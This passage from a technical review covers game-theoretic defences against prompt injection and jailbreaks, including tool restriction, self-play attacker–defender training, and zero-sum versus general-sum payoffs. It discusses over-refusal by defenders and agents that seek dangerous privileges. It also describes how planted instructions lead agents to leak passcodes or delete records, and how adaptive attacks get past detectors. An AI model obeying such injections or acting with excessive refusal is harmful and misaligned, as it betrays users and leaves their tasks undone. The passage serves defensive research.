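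(v/μ) × rx / (rx + m) − c_A x

Here v is the attacker's gain per unit of time while the exploit works, r is the attacker's discovery rate per unit of effort, and c_A is the cost of a unit of effort. The defender finds vulnerabilities at rate m (which no longer means the share of willing attackers) and repairs compromises at rate μ, so a compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The fraction in the middle is the attacker's chance of finding a vulnerability before the defender does.

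The first bit of effort is the most productive. It raises the chance of winning by r/m per unit of effort, and each win is worth v/μ. If even that first bit costs more than it earns, the attacker does best not to search at all. This happens when

m × μ ≥ vr / c_A

Deterrence depends on the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates, so a defender can make up for being slow at one by being fast at the other. In the paper's main numerical example, v = 4 and r = c_A = 1, so the product must reach 4 to deter the attacker. The defender's rates start at m = μ = 1, and the attacker wins half of the races. The defender can deter the attacker by finding vulnerabilities four times as fast, repairing compromises four times as fast, or doing both twice as fast.

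Below that threshold, the attacker's best effort and resulting chance of success are

x = (√(θm/μ) − m) / r and P(compromise) = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

where θ stands for vr/c_A. A better defence always lowers the chance of a compromise, but it can make the attacker try harder. If effort costs 0.25 instead of 1, θ is 16. When the defender then raises m from 1 to 4, the attacker's effort rises from 3 to 4 while the chance of a compromise falls from 75% to 50%. A registry that judged its defences by counting attempted attacks would wrongly conclude that they had got worse.

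### How much protection is worth buying?

The defender wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its expected loss, which may mean letting some attacks succeed. In the main example, a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. Let κ be the price of raising the discovery rate by one and η the price of raising the repair rate by one. The best policy depends on these prices:

- If κ is at least 2 and η is at least 6, the defender buys nothing and accepts the attacks.
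- If κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25, it buys just enough to deter the attacker.
- At other prices, it improves discovery, repair or both, and the attacker continues to search.

Majumdar and Chavan work through a case of the third kind, with κ = 1.5 and η = 2. The table compares its solution with the two alternatives. The costs in the last three columns follow from their formulas.

| Policy | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of compromise | Mean compromise time | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
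|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Best policy | 1.089 | 1.633 | 1/3 | 0.204 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest full deterrence | 2.309 | 1.732 | 0 | 0 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

The mean compromise time counts opportunities without a compromise as zero, so it equals the chance of a compromise divided by the repair rate. Under the best policy, this is (1/3)/1.633 = 0.204. Full deterrence is possible, but the extra protection would cost more than the losses it would prevent.

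In this case, cheaper repair makes compromises shorter but not rarer. When repair costs 4 per unit, the best policy has a discovery rate of 1.540 and a repair rate of 1.155. If the cost falls to 2, the mean compromise time under the best policy falls from 0.289 to 0.204, but the chance of a compromise stays at one in three. This is because the defender repairs faster and lowers its discovery rate to save money, which leaves the product of the two rates, and therefore the attacker's chance of success, unchanged. If the defender repaired faster while keeping its discovery rate fixed, compromises would also become rarer, because winning the race would be worth less to the attacker.

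Repair is particularly valuable when attacks are cheap. In another experiment, with κ = 0.6 and η = 1.2, Majumdar and Chavan cut the cost of the attacker's effort to 0.125. The defender's best policy is then to spend only on repair. This gives a mean compromise time of 0.30 and a total cost of 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who can improve only discovery. This suggests that a registry facing malicious tools that cost a few cents each could gain more from removing bad tools quickly than from finding slightly more of them before publication.

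These numbers come from parameters that Majumdar and Chavan call "illustrative rather than calibrated", and nobody has measured the discovery rates, repair rates or attack costs needed to apply the model to a real registry. Their simulations agree closely with the formulas, but they draw random times from the same model, so the agreement supports the algebra but isn't evidence about how real attackers behave. The model also treats each vulnerability as a separate race that ends with the first repair. An attacker who reuses a method against many systems could gain much more from one success, which would make deterrence harder.

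### Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

A defender can also reduce V by giving the agent fewer tools. Many clients give an agent every tool from every connected server for a whole session. If an indirect prompt injection succeeds, the attacker can use tools that the user's task doesn't need.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, treat the choice of permitted tools as a Stackelberg game. The defender chooses a set S of tools, and the attacker, who controls some content that the agent reads, then chooses which permitted tool to enter through. From there, the attacker can move to another tool if the output of the first can serve as input to the second. The defender's problem is

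min over S of [ max over e in S of |Reach(e, S) ∩ H| / |H| ]

H is the set of high-risk tools, such as those that send data out or make irreversible changes. Reach(e, S) is the set of permitted tools the attacker can get to from the entry tool e. Vertical bars denote the number of tools in a set, so the fraction in the brackets is the share of high-risk tools within the attacker's reach. The defender may choose only sets of permitted tools that still let the agent complete its tasks at an acceptable rate.

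For example, an agent might have to email a customer a product's current price and delete an old draft whose location the user supplies. It has four tools: file search, a web reader, email and file deletion. The last two are high-risk. The price is in the company's files and on its website. File search returns text that the agent can email and file locations that it can pass to the deletion tool, while the web reader returns only such text.

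| Permitted tools | Can the agent do the task? | High-risk tools the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| File search, email, deletion | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Web reader, email, deletion | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| File search, web reader | No | 0 of 2 |

The defender should choose the third set. The second set has as many tools, but an attacker who enters through file search can reach both of the dangerous ones.

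PRISM finds out which tools a task needs by removing tools in a sandbox and checking whether the agent still succeeds. In one case, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. In 31% of runs with full access, the agent used a terminal to search the logs. Without the terminal, it still succeeded by reading a copy of the logs with another tool. The only high-risk tool an attacker could reach in the final permitted set was the one that files reports.

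Luo and colleagues tested the method on 325 tasks and 160 tools from AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu, which are sets of simulated tasks. The table gives averages over four language models, all from 2024. Progent is a rival system in which developers write rules for what an agent may do.

| Method | Tasks completed | Tools available | High-risk tools within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
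| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM without the attacker's move | 77.8% | – | 27.3% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

Without the game's model of the attacker's choice (third row), PRISM completes almost as many tasks but leaves many more high-risk tools within reach. Results were weakest on ToolEmu, where the agent completed 71.3% of tasks and the attacker could reach 23.6% of high-risk tools. In 486 injection tests from AgentDojo, agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of cases with PRISM, compared with 58.2% with full access. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that required permission to change something.

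If every high-risk tool were equally valuable to an attacker, cutting the reach to 15.9% would lower V from $100 to about $16 and the required detection rate to 0.09. But the measure gives a payment tool the same weight as a tool that posts comments, and an attacker who wants money loses nothing if the payment tool remains within reach. The map of how tools connect is also incomplete: in 200 checks, it included about 94% of the tools that an attacker reached, and it missed seven cases in which the agent passed on credentials in ordinary language.

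PRISM also assumes that the danger comes from planted text. It controls which tools the agent may call but doesn't restrict what a tool's own code does. A Trojan invoice converter that the task needs would stay in the permitted set and could copy the user's passwords. To limit that damage, the defender would have to run the tool in an environment where it can't read the passwords or can't send them anywhere.

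### A game between a defence and the agent it protects

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also restricts an agent's tools, but updates the restrictions at every step. It runs on the MCP server and uses a language model to predict what state the agent's next action will lead to. It then removes tools that could cause serious harm in that state, and blocks the action if the state is itself unsafe. For example, an agent that needs to let some traffic through a firewall might turn the whole firewall off. If SafeMCP has removed the tool for doing that, the agent can open a single port instead.

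Wang and colleagues call this a "Cooperative Stackelberg Power Game". SafeMCP is the leader and chooses which tools are available. The agent is the follower and picks whichever of those tools best serves the user's request. The game is cooperative because harm is not an objective of either player, and the agent does not try to get around the restrictions. "Power" means the set of actions available to the agent. At equilibrium, SafeMCP permits exactly those actions that have no chance of leading to an unsafe state.

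The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists whenever the agent isn't already in an unsafe state, but the proof has a gap. It defines a state as unsafe if a disaster has happened or if every available action is certain to lead to one, and claims that every other state offers at least one action with no risk. But if every action carries a 50% risk of disaster, the state isn't unsafe by this definition and still has no risk-free action. The proof works if the outcome of each action is certain, but many tools are less predictable.

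The experiments are more informative. ToolEmu tests whether agents cause accidents when instructions are unclear. PowerSeeking Bench, which Wang and colleagues built themselves, tests whether agents acquire dangerous privileges to finish a task. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test and agent | Safety without SafeMCP | Safety with SafeMCP | Usefulness without SafeMCP | Usefulness with SafeMCP |
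|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu, GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ToolEmu, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| PowerSeeking Bench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| PowerSeeking Bench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Safety improved in every case. Usefulness fell on ToolEmu, noticeably for Claude, but rose on PowerSeeking Bench, where removing a dangerous option often led the agent to finish the task safely. SafeMCP was trained on simulated tasks that used tools from ToolEmu, which may have improved its results on that benchmark. On Agent-SafetyBench, whose environments were not part of its training, it raised GPT-4o's average safety score from 31.2% to 77.6%.

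Wang and colleagues also used the AgentHarm benchmark to test SafeMCP against requests from malicious users. SafeMCP reduced GPT-4o's score on harmful tasks from 0.51 to 0.17, while its score on harmless ones fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. But none of these tests included attacks adapted to get around SafeMCP. SafeMCP's predictions come from a language model that reads the agent's history, including tool outputs, so an attacker who controls a tool's output may be able to mislead SafeMCP as well as the agent.

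## What does a zero-sum model get wrong about prompt injection?

In SafeMCP's game, neither player wants to cause harm. By contrast, several other models of attacks on language models are zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This assumption is convenient and sometimes accurate. But someone who plants instructions in a web page usually wants money or data rather than the greatest possible damage, and the agent's user wants a task done. A zero-sum model can easily leave out both facts.

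### What the zero-sum assumption offers

A minimax strategy limits the defender's expected loss whatever the attacker wants. To find it, the defender needs to know only which attacks are possible and how much damage each would do. This is useful against prompt injection, because the same planted text could come from a thief, a competitor or a prankster.

Minimax strategies are also fairly easy to compute. Suppose the defender picks a configuration z at random with probability σ(z), and attack a then costs the defender loss(z, a) on average. The best probabilities solve

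minimise v, subject to Σ σ(z) × loss(z, a) ≤ v for every attack a

where the sum runs over all configurations and the probabilities add up to 1. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Lin and colleagues use one of the same form in their sensor-placement game. If the attacker has different aims and observes the defender's policy, they need a separate linear programme for each response the attacker might make, and the defender then takes the best of the solutions. An attacker who can target any combination of 20 tools has about a million possible responses.

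Zero-sum games are also convenient for training language models, because one judge can score each exchange and the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed.

### A guarantee of safe answers

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a training method based on this idea in which one language model plays both sides. As the attacker, the model rewrites a starting prompt to disguise the prompt's purpose, and as the defender it answers the rewritten prompt. In the theoretical version of the game, a judge gives an unsafe answer −1, a refusal 0, and a safe answer 0 or more depending on its quality. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it.

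Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, even prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender would answer some prompt unsafely. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1.
2. The attacker is already doing as well as possible at equilibrium, so the equilibrium score must also be −1.
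3. The defender could then raise the score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so its strategy wasn't an equilibrium strategy after all.

"Safe" here means whatever the judge scores as safe. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), whose related system *MAGIC* has separate attacker and defender models, object that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. They are right if the defender chooses its answers at random, as language models usually do. Suppose the attacker always sends a harmful request on which the defender can score at most 0. On another prompt, the defender would give a good answer worth 1 with probability 0.6 and an unsafe answer worth −1 with probability 0.4. The defender's average score on that prompt would be 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it.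 The defender has no reason to improve its answer either, because the attacker never sends that prompt. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though 40% of the defender's answers to the second prompt would be unsafe. The original proof holds if the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Since the defender can always refuse and score at least 0, its best response never scores below 0, so every answer it might give is safe.

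In practice, training improved the models but left them far from this ideal. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26,000 starting prompts. The table shows the attack success rate for three of these models before and after training. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of disguised harmful prompts, while PAIR and X-Teaming adapt their attacks to the model's replies.

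| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 95% in attack success rate seems to refer to undisguised harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, still succeeded most of the time against each of the three models in the table.

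Training against an attacker that adapts seems to help the defender. When Liu and colleagues trained the 14B model only as a defender, against fixed attacks, 50.5% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 37.2% after self-play. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

These experiments are about jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, so a refusal mostly hurts the attacker. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker controls only some of what the agent reads, so a refusal can leave the user's task unfinished.

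### Why refusing everything is also an equilibrium

Suppose an agent processes 1,000 emails a day and saves its user $2 on each. One email contains planted instructions that cost the user $500 if the agent obeys them. An agent that obeys everything is worth $1,500 a day, while one that refuses everything is worth nothing. But a zero-sum game that scores only the attack gives the first agent −$500 and the second $0, so it ranks the agent that refuses everything higher.

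*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that refusing every request can be an optimal defence in a zero-sum game. The paper studies attacks split into harmless-looking pieces and spread over a conversation. The defender scores −1 if the whole conversation turns out harmful and 0 otherwise, and the attacker scores the opposite. Proposition 6.1 assumes that a conversation in which the defender refuses every request is never harmful. A defender that always refuses then scores 0, the highest possible score, against every attacker, so refusing everything is a minimax strategy. It is also part of a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker can't change the outcome by switching strategy. The proposition extends an earlier result to several turns. That result comes from a paper by La Malfa and others (2026) on a training method called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play.

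The assumption about refusals is less safe for agents than for chatbots. If an attacker wants to stall an agent that monitors for server failures, the attack succeeds when the agent stops work.

Liu and colleagues' theoretical game has the same useless equilibrium, even though good answers score more than refusals. If the attacker sends only requests on which the defender can score at most 0, refusing everything is a best response. The attacker gains nothing by switching to harmless questions, because the defender refuses those too and the score stays at 0. Subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out, because refusing a harmless question isn't the best response to it.

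Liu and colleagues deal with the problem in training by making half of the starting prompts harmless. The attacker rewrites some of them to look suspicious, and earns a reward for keeping each prompt's original intent. The main reward has one part for avoiding harmful answers and another for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth one point, the defender's scores are:

| Prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
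|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The defender now loses two points by refusing a harmless prompt when it could have answered safely. Because the game is still zero-sum, the attacker gains those two points. That fits an attacker who wants to sabotage the agent, but a thief gains nothing when an agent refuses to summarise an honest web page. The distortion may not matter much in training, where the attacker's job is to find weaknesses, but it matters more if somebody uses the model to predict what real attackers will do.

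Over-refusal is also a problem in practice. Liu and colleagues compared their method, Self-RedTeam, with LLM-LAT, an earlier defence that almost eliminated harmful answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, LLM-LAT also cut the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the model answered about 95% of them.

La Malfa and colleagues propose to keep safety and usefulness separate:

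maximise the worst-case usefulness to honest users, subject to zero successful attacks

Usefulness runs from 0 to 1, and a defender gets no credit for refusing when the user needed an answer. A defender that always refuses still satisfies the safety condition, but any safe defender that helps every honest user at least sometimes now scores higher. In this formulation, a defender can't make up for a successful attack by being more helpful elsewhere, as it could if the reward added safety and usefulness together.

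The repair works only if some defence is both safe and useful, and this depends on what the defender can see. Suppose an agent's next step is to email a report to some address. This is harmless if the user supplied the address but dangerous if a planted instruction did. An agent that sees only the current step can't tell the two cases apart, so it must either refuse both or sometimes help the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues prove this for any defender without memory. They also show that remembering a fixed number of recent messages isn't enough in general, because the decisive message may be older.

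Their solution is a running record of whatever matters for safety, which they call a watchman. If the record always shows correctly whether the next answer is safe, and a few further conditions hold, the defender can stop every attack and still be useful. With an imperfect monitor, the guarantees are weaker:

P(successful attack) ≤ number of turns × miss rate

usefulness ≥ (1 − false-alarm rate) × usefulness with a perfect monitor

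The second bound also assumes that usefulness adds up turn by turn. Over 20 turns, a 1% miss rate allows up to a 20% chance of a successful attack. Guaranteeing a chance below 1% would require a miss rate below 0.05% on the inputs the monitor handles worst, because an attacker can seek those out. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past separate detectors more than 70% of the time, so defences that rely on such detectors are far from stopping every attack.

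La Malfa and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders against each other, and their defenders often refused more harmless requests afterwards. On prompts from WildJailbreak, training lowered the attack success rate against Google's Gemma 4 model from 42.1% to 36.2%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.1% to 10.6%. At these rates, if 1% of requests were malicious, the defender would refuse about 176 more harmless requests for each extra attack it stopped. For Qwen3.6, on test prompts like those used in training, refusals rose by only 0.3 percentage points while attack success fell from 17% to 7.7%. Ordinary requests may also trigger fewer refusals than WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which imitate harmful ones.

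### When attacker and defender value tools differently

Even a model that counts usefulness can give wrong results if its payoffs misstate what the attacker wants. Suppose an agent has a deletion tool and an email tool, and a human reviewer can check calls to only one of them in each session. An injected instruction could make the agent delete company records, which would cost the company $10,000 and be worth $1,000 to the attacker, perhaps as a favour to a competitor. Or it could make the agent email out a customer list, which would cost the company $4,000 and be worth $4,000 to the attacker. If the reviewer is checking the tool that the attacker targets, the attack fails and neither side gains or loses.

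Let p be the probability that the reviewer checks the deletion tool. The company expects to lose 10(1 − p) if the attacker targets that tool and 4p if the attacker targets the email tool. A company that treats the game as zero-sum makes these losses equal, so

10(1 − p) = 4p, which gives p = 10/14 ≈ 0.71

The company then loses 2.86 on average whichever tool the attacker chooses, and no other policy has a lower worst case.

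But this attacker expects to gain only 1 − p from the deletion tool and 4p from the email tool. These gains are equal at p = 0.2. If the company checks the deletion tool in just over 20% of sessions and the attacker knows this, the attacker targets the email tool, which the reviewer checks in almost 80% of sessions. The company's average loss falls to about 0.8. But if the company is wrong about the attacker's values and the attacker targets the deletion tool, the average loss is about 8.

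The company can also choose a policy between these two. The last column shows how much the deletion attack would have to be worth to the attacker to become the better target, if the email attack is still worth 4.

| Chance of checking the deletion tool | Loss if the attacker targets email | Loss if the attacker targets deletion | Attacker switches to deletion if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
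| Just over 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 10 |

The first policy has almost no margin for error. At 0.4, the company loses an extra 0.8 but keeps the attacker away from the deletion tool, even if that attack is worth more than twice as much to the attacker as the company thought. On average, the first policy does better than the zero-sum policy when the chance of an attack on the deletion tool is below about 29%.

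The improvement from 2.86 to 0.8 depends entirely on the attacker knowing the policy. If the attacker can't observe it, the equilibrium has the reviewer check the deletion tool exactly 20% of the time and the attacker target it 29% of the time. The company's average loss then returns to 2.86. Knowing the attacker's values helps the company only if it can use its policy to influence what the attacker targets.

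The zero-sum policy also deters attackers poorly. It leaves the email tool unchecked 71% of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 2.86 from attacking it. Under the tailored policy, the attacker expects to gain only about 0.8 from either tool. If an attack costs 1 to prepare, the tailored policy deters the attacker completely. The zero-sum policy prepares for the most harmful attack but leaves a less harmful one profitable, so the company keeps losing 2.86 per attack.

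### The cost of assuming the worst

In the two-tool game, the company can calculate how much it loses by being cautious. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) measures a similar loss in a simulated network of 50 computers. An attacker spreads ransomware and wins by controlling more than 80% of the network. The defender wins by removing the attacker or holding out for 500 steps. The defender can scan computers, make them harder to break into or restore them to a clean state, but some of its alerts are false alarms.

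Both sides learned by trial and error over 3,000 games. In the pessimistic version, the attacker could see everything the defender saw. In the optimistic version, the attacker saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and didn't know how vulnerable any of them were. Galinkin and colleagues then tested each trained defender in 500 games against attackers of both kinds, and against a scripted attacker that neither defender had faced in training.

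The defender trained on pessimistic assumptions did worse on average than the optimistic one, although each did relatively better in the setting it had trained in. Both did well against the scripted attacker. Restoring computers, the action with the largest penalty, made up 41.9% of the pessimistic defender's moves and 33.4% of the optimistic defender's. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker's knowledge leads a defender to overreact to false alarms.

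Some of the pessimistic defender's poor performance comes from the learning method, so this result doesn't show that minimax strategies themselves are at fault. A true minimax defender would get the best possible result against its worst opponent, whereas the pessimistic defender settled on a strategy that only kept its losses small, and longer training made it worse. Although the study is about the attacker's knowledge rather than its aims, it's relevant to systems such as Self-RedTeam, which also learn by playing against an attacker. If the training opponent is very strong, a defender may learn to limit its losses when it could have learned to win.

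### When zero-sum results still hold

A zero-sum model works even when the payoffs aren't equal and opposite, as long as the defender's payoff is always the same negative multiple of the attacker's. Lin and colleagues found that commitment gains nothing in this case. Suppose the attacker in the two-tool example gained 5 from deletion and 2 from the leaked customer list, half of what the company loses in each case. The attacker would be indifferent between the tools at p = 0.71, the value the zero-sum calculation gives for the reviewer, so the company would gain nothing by studying the attacker's motives.

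Fraudulent payments are close to zero-sum, because the attacker receives roughly what the user loses, minus the cost of moving the money. Deleted files and stolen passwords fit the zero-sum model less well.

Lin and colleagues also prove a result under a weaker condition. It compares how much detection changes each side's payoff, and requires the ratio of these changes to be the same for every target. In the running registry example, an undetected attack costs the registry $200 and earns the developer V − c = $90. If the registry catches the tool, it loses nothing (leaving aside the cost of inspection) and the developer loses c + F = $60. Detection therefore changes the registry's payoff by $200 and the developer's by $150, a ratio of 4/3. Adding the registry's payoff to 4/3 of the developer's gives the same total in both cases:

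- Undetected: −200 + (4/3 × 90) = −80
- Detected: 0 + (4/3 × −60) = −80

Once an attack is under way, the registry gains $1.33 for every dollar by which better detection lowers the developer's expected payoff. If this ratio is the same for every kind of tool, the registry's equilibrium strategy minimises the attacker's best expected payoff, so a zero-sum calculation using the attacker's payoffs can find that strategy.

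The zero-sum calculation still leaves out the value of preventing the attack, which changes the total payoff from −80 to 0. Lin and colleagues prove that a defender can't gain more from commitment than the difference between the largest and smallest of these totals, which is $80 here if there is only one tool to attack. That $80 is 4/3 of the penalty F plus the building cost c. If F and c were both zero, the total would always be zero, and the registry would gain nothing from commitment.

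Many prompt injections come close to that case, since planting text on a web page takes very little money or effort and few attackers expect to be penalised. Ignoring deterrence therefore makes a zero-sum model of these attacks only slightly less accurate. The model's accuracy then depends mainly on whether the ratio of the defender's loss to the attacker's gain is similar for every tool the agent can use, and nobody has yet measured attackers' gains.

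## What happens when attacker and defender models are trained against each other?

The safety theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC describe a defender that is already at equilibrium, but don't show how to reach that equilibrium. Linear programming can't find it, because nobody can list every prompt or injection an attacker might write. Researchers instead use self-play, in which an attacker model and a defender model train against each other, and hope that the pair ends up near an equilibrium.

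### How self-play works

Self-play against prompt injection repeats five steps:

1. The training program picks a task for the defender (such as booking a flight), a goal for the attacker (such as obtaining a password) and a place where the attacker may write (such as the body of one email).
2. The attacker model writes an injection for that place.
3. The defender model works on the task, calls tools and reads the injection along the way.
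4. A checking program determines whether the attacker achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the task.
5. Each model receives a reward for its own result, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

Each update moves a model a small step towards a best response to the other's current behaviour. If neither model could gain by changing its behaviour, they are at a Nash equilibrium. But reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally, so training can also stall before reaching equilibrium because the attacker never tries an attack that would work.

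Training may also cycle. Suppose the attacker has two disguises for an injection, a fake administrator's notice and a fake error message, and the defender can resist only one at a time. The attacker uses the notice until the defender learns to resist it, then switches to the error message. The defender learns to resist the error message but loses its resistance to the notice, so the attacker switches back. At equilibrium, both sides would choose at random with equal probabilities, and half the attacks would succeed. When training cycles, nearly every attack succeeds just after each switch.

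One remedy is to train against past opponents as well as the current one. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if each player keeps choosing a best response to the other's average past play, the averages converge to an equilibrium in any zero-sum game with finitely many choices. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that the same procedure can cycle forever in a general-sum game. Language models only approximate best responses, so Robinson's result is only a rough guide to whether their training will converge, even in zero-sum games.

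Another remedy is to replay old failures. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one model to play both attacker and defender in a jailbreak game, with rewards that always add up to 1. Their system stores prompts that beat the defender and goals on which the attacker failed, then replays them until the model handles them well. It gives priority to the worst failures and to those it has rarely replayed.

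### Who moves when

A jailbreak can take several turns, and the attacker learns something from each reply. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models such a conversation as a game tree. In each round the defender accepts, rejects or redirects a request, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next prompt. This makes the defender the leader and the attacker the follower. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, while any other ending gives both players 0.

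The tree shows why a reply that looks safe can be a mistake. In one example, the attacker asks the model to play a character who likes explosions, and the model declines but offers a safer tip. The attacker then asks how the character would explain that tip, and may get the harmful answer. A defender who works backwards from the end of the conversation would see that offering the tip gives the attacker another move. But with these payoffs, refusing everything is again an optimal defence.

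The full tree is far too large to search, so Han and Zhu's "Purple Agent" samples it using a method from robot motion planning. The agent simulates follow-up prompts, stores any that cause a jailbreak, and blocks new prompts very close to them in meaning. The agent runs while the model is in use and doesn't retrain the model.

In tests on DeepSeek-V3, an attacker that used rewards to guide its search averaged 79.0 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the Purple Agent defence and 39.4 with it, which is still about one every five rounds. The attacker used the same kind of search that the defence simulates, so the defence probably looks more effective here than it would against other attacks. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocked prompts that ordinary users would be little affected, but they report no test on harmless requests.

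They describe the defended system as moving towards a "local equilibrium", in which the attacker's average success with prompts similar to a blocked one is close to zero. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because an attacker would choose the best of the similar prompts. If one in 50 works, the average is only 2%, but an attacker who can try all 50 will succeed.

MAGIC uses a shorter sequence, in which the attacker writes a prompt and the defender answers it. Its safety theorem assumes that refusals are safe, which is less certain for agents than for chatbots.

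Wen and colleagues followed the order of the game in training. They froze the attacker while the defender learned to answer its prompts, then froze the defender while the attacker learned to beat it, and repeated the cycle. Ordinary models often refused to write attacks, so they first trained the attacker on examples of 20 kinds of disguise. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B. The Self-RedTeam figures differ from those in the previous section because Wen and colleagues ran their own tests of it.

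| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised prompts | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| AutoDAN-turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

The first two rows are fixed sets of prompts. The other attacks adapt to the model, and MAGIC helped much less against them. During training, MAGIC's attacker improved at first, but further progress became harder, which Wen and colleagues interpret as the game reaching an equilibrium. But AutoDAN-turbo beat the trained defender more than half the time, so there were still effective attacks that MAGIC's attacker had not found.

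Letting the attacker learn didn't reduce attack success on every test. When Wen and colleagues kept the attacker frozen throughout, 12.7% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC, in which the attacker also learns. But the full MAGIC defender refused fewer harmless prompts, answering 94.5% of them in another test, compared with 81.2% for the defender trained against the frozen attacker.

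### A game played through tool outputs

An attacker who plants text in tool outputs has less control than one who talks to the model directly. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, model this as a partially observed Markov game. "Markov" means that the current state of the game, including the contents of the tools and everything both players have done, contains all the information needed to work out the chances of what happens next. Neither player sees the whole state:

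- The defender sees the user's request, its own instructions and whatever the tools return, but doesn't know which parts of that text the attacker wrote.
- The attacker sees its goal, the text around the place where it can write, the defender's public messages and tool calls, its own earlier attempts, and whether it has yet to achieve the goal. It doesn't see the defender's private instructions or reasoning.

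The defender might ignore an injection on a product page, for example. The attacker sees this and writes a different one for the checkout page. The defender may then complete the purchase and send the attacker the user's one-time passcode.

Against the untrained defender, an attacker limited to three injections per task succeeded 38.8% of the time when it could see the defender's actions and its own earlier attempts, and 29.6% when it could see neither.

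At the end of each task, the players receive these rewards (the attacker's 0.05 is for writing injections in the correct format):

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds, whether or not the task is complete | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Attack fails, task complete | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Attack fails, task incomplete | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.15 |

The sum varies because the defender cares about the task and the attacker, like the thief in the previous section, doesn't. A defender that refuses everything scores −0.2, so it has a reason to attempt tasks. But a defender that completes two tasks safely and is compromised on three scores the same as one that refuses all five, since 2 × 1.2 = 3 × 0.8 when gains and losses are measured from the −0.2 for refusing. A company whose agent handles passwords would want a much larger penalty for a successful attack.

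CoER trains the players in three stages, with both starting from the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B:

1. The attacker learns to imitate 3,995 successful attacks by stronger models. Without this head start it would rarely succeed, and so would have little to learn from.
2. The two models train against each other. In 40% of the attacked tasks the current versions meet, in 50% one of them meets a saved older version of the other, and in 10% the defender faces fixed attack templates.
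3. Saved attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The defender then learns to imitate 5,760 runs in which these models completed the task safely. In about 15% of the runs, no attack was triggered.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defenders against one trained attacker, with its weights frozen, on 1,187 combinations of user task and attack goal that were not in the training data. They also ran 157 tasks without attacks. The figures are averages over three evaluations of a single training run.

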